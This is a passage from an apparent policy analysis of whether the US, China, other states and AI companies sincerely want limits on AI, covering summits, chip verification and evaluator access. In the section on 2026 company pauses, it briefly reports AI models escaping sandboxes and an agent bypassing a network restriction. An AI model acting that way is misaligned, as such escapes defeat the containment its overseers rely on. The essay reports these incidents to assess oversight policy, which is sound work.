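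If another company took a clear lead, a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would no longer favour Anthropic. Anthropic's continued support for one would then be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the essays of 2026. Internal messages that came out through a lawsuit or an investigation would also be much stronger evidence, particularly if they showed executives discussing the risks in the same terms as in public.

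None of this would settle whether Anthropic wants an agreement that China could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China's AI development to bargain for a joint slowdown. Amodei has asked for talks and for firm controls but has not offered to trade one for the other. Washington could ask Anthropic whether it would support easing the chip controls in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify in both countries. A company that wanted the controls mainly to make slowing down safe would need them much less once such a deal was in force, though it might reasonably want to keep some in case China broke the agreement. If it refused to ease any of them on any terms, it would appear to want the slowdown as a way to preserve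 the American lead.

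## Chinese and other government proposals on AI, and how they were received

In April 2018 diplomats met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human approving each attack. On 13 April China's delegation said it wanted a new agreement "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 26 states in favour of a ban that month, and China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them.

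Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that the offer covered little. The delegation stressed that the ban would apply only to use, so armies could still develop, build and store the weapons, as they could with poison gas under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. A Chinese position paper released a few days earlier also defined the weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, work without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn on its own until its abilities exceeded human expectations.

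China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept these five traits and proposed banning systems with all of them. Other systems would be "acceptable", however autonomous, as long as humans could suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate its own.

Requiring all five traits makes the ban much narrower. Suppose every autonomous weapon is lethal and one in five has each of the other four traits, independently. A ban on weapons with all five traits would then cover one in 625, while a ban on weapons with at least one of the other four would cover 59%. The real share may be even lower than one in 625, because few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that might attack their own troops. Since the laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks, China would have given up almost nothing it was likely to use.

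The scope test from the section on space weapons also counts against China's definition. Checking whether a drone can learn beyond human expectations would be no easier for inspectors than checking whether it chooses its own targets, so the difficulty of verification does not explain why China included the first and left out the second. In 2022 China gave a different reason, at least candid about its interests, that general restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

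### How critics and defenders read the Chinese position

Kania doubted that the commitment would stop China from building autonomous weapons. On the day of the announcement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones. The Chinese military's dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets, a much broader definition than the one China's diplomats used. Kania suggested that Beijing might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion matters more, while keeping its own options open.

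She also gave a reason to take Chinese talk of human control seriously. The military is the armed wing of the Communist Party and centralises its command. It hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom, so it is reluctant to give machines more.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, found both active ethical debate and strategic ambiguity in Chinese official, military and academic writing on military AI. One of the main principles in that debate is human control under the Party's leadership. Chinese authors use the ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security.

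A ruling party that fears losing control of its own army has a selfish and probably lasting reason to keep humans in command. China would therefore probably comply with the ban it proposed. The ban resembles the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues described, which states keep easily because the treaties require so little change.

China's position has hardly changed since. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako, reports that China kept the five-part test throughout the 2025 talks. In October 2025, China repeated that it would support negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so China can block that agreement by insisting on its own definition. A government that wanted a treaty soon would have offered to negotiate the definition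 and the treaty together.

In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee to speed up work on the elements of a possible treaty. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. Mako calls China's stance comfortable and low-risk. That seems right, although the United States and Russia were even less supportive.

### What Beijing has asked for on general AI

In July 2025 China proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. By September 2026 the World AI Cooperation Organisation had opened in Shanghai. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join.

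Fu spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. According to Xinhua, he asked governments to improve their regulation and emergency response, and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. He wanted them to develop military AI cautiously, avoid an arms race and ensure humans always make the final decision. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

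Xi Jinping had spoken more directly about the danger at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

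All of these proposals called for governance, but none named anything that China would stop or delay, such as training runs above a certain size. Chinese officials have opposed limits of that kind. The 2018 position paper rejected any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology", as Kania quoted it, and Fu told the Security Council that development deserved as much weight as security.

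Some Chinese statements come closer to an offer. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, said it was necessary to regulate AI's development and ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The 2022 working paper urged countries to show more self-restraint in research on autonomous weapons. But neither statement specified a limit, and Zhang did not say who would decide when to press the button.

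Several of Fu's requests would burden the United States more than China. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. If governments accepted those principles, Washington would find its chip controls harder to defend. China must pay for the new organisation's offices and meetings, but in return it gets a leading role among countries that may buy its technology. Asia Times reported that at the July conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones. Those countries may well benefit too, but the organisation is poor evidence that China would slow its own laboratories.

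### The summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen in November. Hours before the Washington meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also."

Xi sounded different at the White House, where he said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two statements are less contradictory than they seem, because Xi did not propose any rule that would have changed what either country was doing. Trump may have been reporting what Chinese officials had told US officials privately, or he may just not have wanted to be alone in refusing.

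The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late the next day. The two governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel.

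On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced a further agreement, on military decisions.

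| Outcome | What the two sides agreed to do | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether it can lead to any rules |
| Incident channel, September | Alert each other to serious incidents | Which incidents count, and what a notice must say |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Nothing specific | What "minimum" means |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Keep humans involved | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

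Setting up the channel required little of either government. Using it would require more, because a government that reports an accident admits a failure and may reveal what its models can do. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Without a definition of those incidents, either side can stay silent without breaking its word. The first report that embarrasses the government sending it will therefore be better evidence of sincerity than the agreement was.

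Sharing a laboratory's test methods could also reveal what its government is worried about. But each side could hand over methods it had already published.

### Two pledges on human control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI includes this pledge in its list of signals from China. The pledge had a clear subject and required little of either side.

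The agreement of November 2026 is broader and vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first described the agreement as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version could be quite burdensome, because if a human had to take part in every decision, neither army could use drones that pick their own targets after losing radio contact. The second version would allow such drones as long as a human had ordered the attack. Both armies presumably work that way already, and it fits the description of "acceptable" systems in China's 2022 paper.

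Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That is true of the second version, which is why the two rivals could agree so easily. A shallow agreement can still be useful in a crisis if officers on both sides know that the other side's leaders, and not a malfunction, caused an attack, but they would have to believe this without being able to check it.

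One advantage of the nuclear pledge as a precedent is that it survived a change of American president, at least in the sense that Trump extended the same idea instead of dropping it. But it gives no evidence about compliance, because a breach would probably stay secret until a war.

### Trump's refusal of global rules

Trump agreed to talk to China about AI, but on 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, he said that working with Xi on rules would hurt American companies. He wanted to preserve the American lead over China and every other country, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

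Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements, which governments had to manage carefully.

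The refusal looks sincere. KSL cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Trump could have proposed a worldwide slowdown, blamed China when it refused, and pleased many voters before the November elections. Governments that make offers for show seldom pass up such a chance. Trump most likely prefers the race to any agreement on offer. That would put the two countries in Deadlock on limits but leave them room to cooperate on accidents.

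As long as Washington rejects global rules on AI in advance, Beijing can call for them with almost no risk of having to carry them out. Xi may be sincere in his appeals, but the American refusal prevents anyone from finding out. Washington could learn more by asking China to propose one specific limit that would bind both countries and say how inspectors would check it.

At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But he also urged the other leaders to use more AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as calling AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth". China seems to want AI to be both widely used and under human control. Neither goal requires China to accept a limit on how capable AI becomes.

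### Is the Chinese concern real?

MIRI makes the fullest case that China wants to coordinate on AI. Besides the 2024 pledge and the speeches by Xi and Zhang, it cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning about "reckless competition among countries" and China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety that the United States also signed. MIRI campaigns for an agreement, so it naturally chose the hopeful statements.

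A sceptic can reply that nearly every government says humans should control AI. Suppose an observer gives China a 30% chance of sincerely wanting joint limits, and thinks a sincere government would say this 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. One such statement then raises the estimate to only 31%. MIRI lists seven main statements or commitments by the Chinese government. If each were independent evidence of the same strength, together they would raise the estimate from 30% to about 38%. The true increase should be smaller, because Chinese officials repeat an agreed line and so their statements are not independent.

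The content of the statements is better evidence of sincerity than their number. A leader who only wanted to appear cooperative could have talked about jobs, fraud or access for poorer countries. Xi instead spoke of losing control of AI, the danger that could make restraint worthwhile even for a selfish government. This is still easy to say, but it suggests that this argument for restraint has reached the top of the Chinese government.

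China's scientists provide a different kind of evidence about its sincerity. In 2025 they set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest described its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. One of the association's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Another, Yi Zeng, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

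A pause in 2023 would have helped China catch up, so Zeng's signature could also have served his country's interests. But Zeng has said repeatedly that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, including China. The institute's leaders probably mean what they say. Their statements are weaker evidence of the government's sincerity, because it can let respected scientists speak abroad without taking their advice at home. Records of Chinese officials delaying a model because it failed a safety test would be much stronger evidence.

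### The Chinese charge against Washington

Chinese commentators have made the same accusation against the United States. Before the Washington summit, Chen Xia, a Shandong columnist who was not speaking for the government, wrote that the United States "only wants to walk away with maximum political gain at minimum cost". According to Asia Times, he predicted that the talks would produce a few toothless clauses and no movement on chips, and that Washington's wish to contain China would become more obvious after the November elections.

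Chen did well on the first two predictions. The September summit produced a dialogue and a channel but did not ease the chip controls. The third is harder to score. Washington tightened the controls again less than two weeks after the elections, as he had expected, but the timing may have had more to do with a spying scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, which had just strengthened the critics of China in Congress.

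His account of the motive is less convincing. Trump announced the "minimum guardrails" and Bessent announced the military agreement after the elections, when neither announcement could win votes. A president who wanted the maximum political gain from AI safety is also unlikely to have called fears about it a "hoax", as Trump did. The record better fits a government that wanted a little protection against accidents and openly refused more.

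### States without a frontier laboratory

Many other governments have sought stricter limits on autonomous weapons than Washington or Beijing has. In 2023, 14 states, including Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a protocol that would ban autonomous weapons unable to comply with the laws of war and require strict human oversight of the rest. The proposal did not win the consensus it needed. In September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations on a binding agreement.

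Costa Rica has no army and would give up nothing. Nigeria and the Philippines would give up the option of buying weapons that might help them against insurgents or a stronger neighbour, but all three would lose much less than the countries now building such weapons. They would also be likely to comply, and they have an obvious interest in protection. They lack bargaining power because they have no advanced programme to offer in exchange for another country's restraint. But they can vote together, so that a great power that refuses has to refuse publicly.

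On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

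No British-owned company is at the frontier of AI, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Requiring companies to disclose incidents and admit independent inspectors would therefore affect some British jobs and investment, though it would mainly burden American and Chinese companies. Britain would also gain from independent checks, because its AI Security Institute has experience testing models.

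Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. A fair argument for waiting is that a company could move its work abroad to escape national rules. But waiting also spares Britain any burden until others agree, and other governments may notice that it has not yet regulated the laboratory in its own capital the way it wants them to regulate theirs.

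Agreement will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus and the United States, as Stan reported, has asked it not to govern AI. China could easily accept the clauses on human oversight and beneficial use, because its leaders already use almost the same words. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it would have to let outsiders learn about its failures and perhaps its shortage of chips. If the final text keeps only the clauses on oversight and beneficial use, every member could sign it without changing anything.

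## Commitments that would test sincerity in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was the first sustained treatment of costly signals in AI. It used Quek's four kinds of cost. The examples below are CSET's, and the last column applies the trust model described earlier.

| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | Would an insincere party refuse? |
|---|---|---|
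| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | Only if someone would punish it for breaking its word |
| Sunk | Licensing rules, test facilities | Seldom, because a developer that is racing also needs tests |
| Installment | Lasting verification, accounts of how data centres use their chips | Often, if outsiders can check the accounts |
| Reducible | Models whose workings people can interpret | Seldom, because such models may also be easier to improve |

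Governments have mostly issued statements, such as pledges on human control of weapons. Companies have gone further, with outside evaluators and pauses in training.

Promises may become less reliable as AI becomes more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Suppose breaking a promise would do a government reputational damage worth 20 units. That would deter the government while it could gain only 10 units by breaking the promise, but not once better AI had raised the gain to 200. Leaders who are sincere now may also change their minds or lose office before they have that power.

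A deposit of money has the same weakness, because a country that AI had made much richer would hardly miss it. A deposit of chips under joint seal might work better, because a country that cheated would need those chips, but both sides would have to replace them as they aged. Patell and Guest also consider acts that would make it very difficult for a country to exploit its lead even if it wanted to. Any such arrangement depends on knowing how many chips each side has and how those chips are being used.

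### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits on AI and divides the work of checking compliance into three jobs. Inspectors have to watch the chips they know about, make sure new chips go to sites they can watch, and find any hidden chips.

The count would begin with each country declaring its chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the serial numbers on a random sample with factory and sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels. Inspectors should therefore also check that the machines work. Visits expose more than the remote methods do, because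 they let outsiders see the layout of a data centre.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The check reveals almost nothing except the location. Someone who controlled the trusted server could fake the result, and the method cannot track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. Engineers have run a rough version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the price of a server network at $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a chip company.

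Inspectors could instead name a chip at random and give its owner 24–48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy. An honest owner would lose the use of one chip for a few days and reveal nothing about the building it came from. A refusal would therefore be quite informative, as with the narrow inspections discussed earlier. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce it, like their other methods, within about a year. They designed these checks to help the United States track chips it had exported. Under a treaty, the United States would also have to let others check American chips.

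### Finding hidden data centres

Undeclared chips are the hardest part of verification. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket. A group of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

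How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals name a cap on the total number of calculations in a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, a hidden site would take this long to reach the cap:

| Hidden site | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
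| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in policing the highest cap but very little in policing the lowest. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so governments would have to lower the cap over time and would gradually lose the ability to check it. A government could also disguise a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000–100,000 chips, although their satellite estimates are based on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because finding rogue data centres looks so difficult.

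### Watching what the chips do

The location of chips does not show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to find out. In one, the developer declares what code and data it used and how many chips were working on each task. A separate computer that both sides trust repeats randomly chosen parts of the work and checks that the results match. Meters on the power supply show whether the declared tasks account for all the work the chips could have done.

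Errors in that last step would help the side with more chips. If the meters could be wrong by 5%, a country with a million declared chips could hide the work of 50,000, while a country with 200,000 could hide the work of only 10,000. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to demand precise meters.

Other methods use either security features built into the chips or separate devices that record the data passing between chips. Built-in features could reveal the most, but Beijing would have to trust chips that American companies designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

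All these methods could expose a developer's most valuable secrets, its models, data and code. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the records confidentially and giving inspectors only the answers they need. But they expect a determined state could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would still require continuous checks on chip use at declared sites. It would also limit how fast chips can exchange data, which would hinder training more than ordinary use.

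### People who could report a violation

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model and check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They can start immediately, but they may learn commercial secrets, and a company can mislead them by showing them only part of its work.

Whistleblowers can reveal projects that no inspector knows about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use but cannot tell how well they would work.

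A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 200 insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 insiders, it is 18%. Whistleblowing will therefore become less useful as AI takes over more of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

Scher, who works for MIRI, also considers clusters of fewer than eight H100 chips effectively undetectable. About half the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that could run on clusters that small. A ban on superintelligence that relied on counting chips alone would therefore leave much of the early research untouched. Inspectors could still slow progress, because testing whether an idea works in a large model takes far more computing.

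### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers train and test models. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI responded by stopping the training and testing of its newest models, and that it said it would abandon the training run in which the incident happened and start a new one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of that pause to 1 October.

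Abandoning a training run wastes the computing already done for it, so OpenAI did lose something by the second pause. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and ChatGPT stayed online. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI had also just launched GPT-6 Astra and was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If it could use the idle training chips to serve customers, it lost less by pausing then than it would have at another time.

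OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, since another escape could have brought lawsuits or new laws, so a pause without a recent accident would be better evidence of sincerity. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, but it did not specify the first threshold.

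After finding three escapes of its own in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Moving the engineers presumably slowed work on its products, but Anthropic itself decided which training was essential.

### What the evaluators may see

The evaluator METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to records of those models' reasoning. The companies kept the right to approve what METR disclosed.

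In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November METR published its view that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in a separate assessment that month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions.

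Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI with limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI agrees the scope with each assessor, can redact confidential information, and can ask to delay publication. Its principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

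Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was backing away from Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the programme met a different commitment, made under a White House accord.

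The retreat is some evidence against the September pledge, though a company may reasonably begin with a pilot. OpenAI did agree to one useful term, which lets Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under. Outsiders may therefore at least learn if OpenAI keeps an important system out of reach. Letting assessors choose training runs at random would be a harder test, because an insincere company could not prepare for them in the same way.

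### Looking for the same evidence in China

No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a comparable safety pause or admitted outside evaluators on these terms. Outsiders can test Chinese companies' open-weight models, a kind of check that most leading American companies do not allow. But testing a published model does not reveal what the company is training next, and Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish.

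Chinese regulators could provide better evidence by refusing to register a leading model on safety grounds and publishing the reason, because they would be accepting a commercial loss for the sake of safety. A safety framework would be weaker evidence unless it included a rule that a specific test result stops a model, and regulators enforced that rule. It is unknown how often they have delayed a frontier model for fear of losing control of it.

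### Narrow talks or an exchange of methods

Before the Beijing summit in May, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, published *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He advised Washington to talk only about safety while tightening chip controls, and argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith while it thought it could catch up. At the two governments' only earlier talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then be frightened enough to accept limits on itself in order to restrain the United States.

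He says nobody could verify an agreement now, but he expects China to keep a later one because superior American AI would help Washington detect cheating. A lead in AI might improve intelligence work, but satellites still could not see a small cluster of chips. With a two-year lead, the United States would also give up more by accepting a limit, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep to it.

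MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) answered McGuire in July in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They thought he was treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They wanted officials and technical experts to instead exchange methods for testing models and preventing misuse, without either side making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. They modeled this on the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, which each country made because it already thought the policy wise.

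This exchange would need little trust and could start immediately, but it would reveal little about whether either government would accept a limit, since each would share only what it was willing to share anyway. It could still produce agreed definitions and working relationships, which a later negotiation would need.

### Do tighter chip controls weaken an American offer?

Both proposals keep chip controls off the agenda, but Beijing will still notice if Washington tightens them during the talks. Suppose Beijing starts out seeing a 40% chance that Washington sincerely wants a limit on both countries. A sincere Washington might tighten the controls half the time to gain leverage, while a Washington that only wanted a bigger lead would do so 90% of the time. If Washington does tighten them, Beijing's estimate of its sincerity would fall to 27%.

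Washington could avoid this by publishing the terms on which it would lift the new controls. If a sincere government would tighten controls and publish such terms half the time, and an insincere one only 10% of the time, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is sincere would rise to 77%. Reagan's zero option worked similarly, because Moscow knew what it had to give up to get rid of the American missiles.

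Tighter controls probably make an American offer of a joint limit less believable, as long as China can do nothing to end them. They matter much less for an exchange of safety methods. The rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two governments still reached their agreement on military decisions.

The controls make verification easier for now by leaving China with fewer chips to hide, but they also give it a reason to build more of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking new chips relies on a handful of companies, nearly all outside China, making the most advanced parts. If China produced more for itself, inspectors would have to enter more Chinese factories.

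### Four questions for the current proposals

The earlier cases suggest asking whether the timing of an offer suited the proposer, what the proposer did when others accepted, what the offer left out, and whether outsiders could inspect the results.

| Proposal | Timing | Response to acceptance | Scope | Openness to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Convenient: Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares | Anthropic admitted evaluators after rivals endorsed the plan. Unknown whether it would slow down if they did | Covers American companies but offers no easing of chip controls | Evaluators, with redactions. Unknown for Chinese inspectors |
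| Xi's calls | Convenient: China was behind and short of chips | Unknown, because Washington rejects global rules | Names no limit on AI's abilities | Unknown, because Xi has proposed no inspections |
| US-China dialogue | Convenient for both: neither had to stop anything | Both set it up. Unknown whether either will report an embarrassing incident | Risks and incidents, with no limit on AI's abilities | None required |
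| Ban on superintelligence | Convenient for most signatories, who were not building it | Unknown, because neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted it | Depends on how the ban defines superintelligence | Continuous checks under the 2025 draft treaty, but small experiments would escape them |
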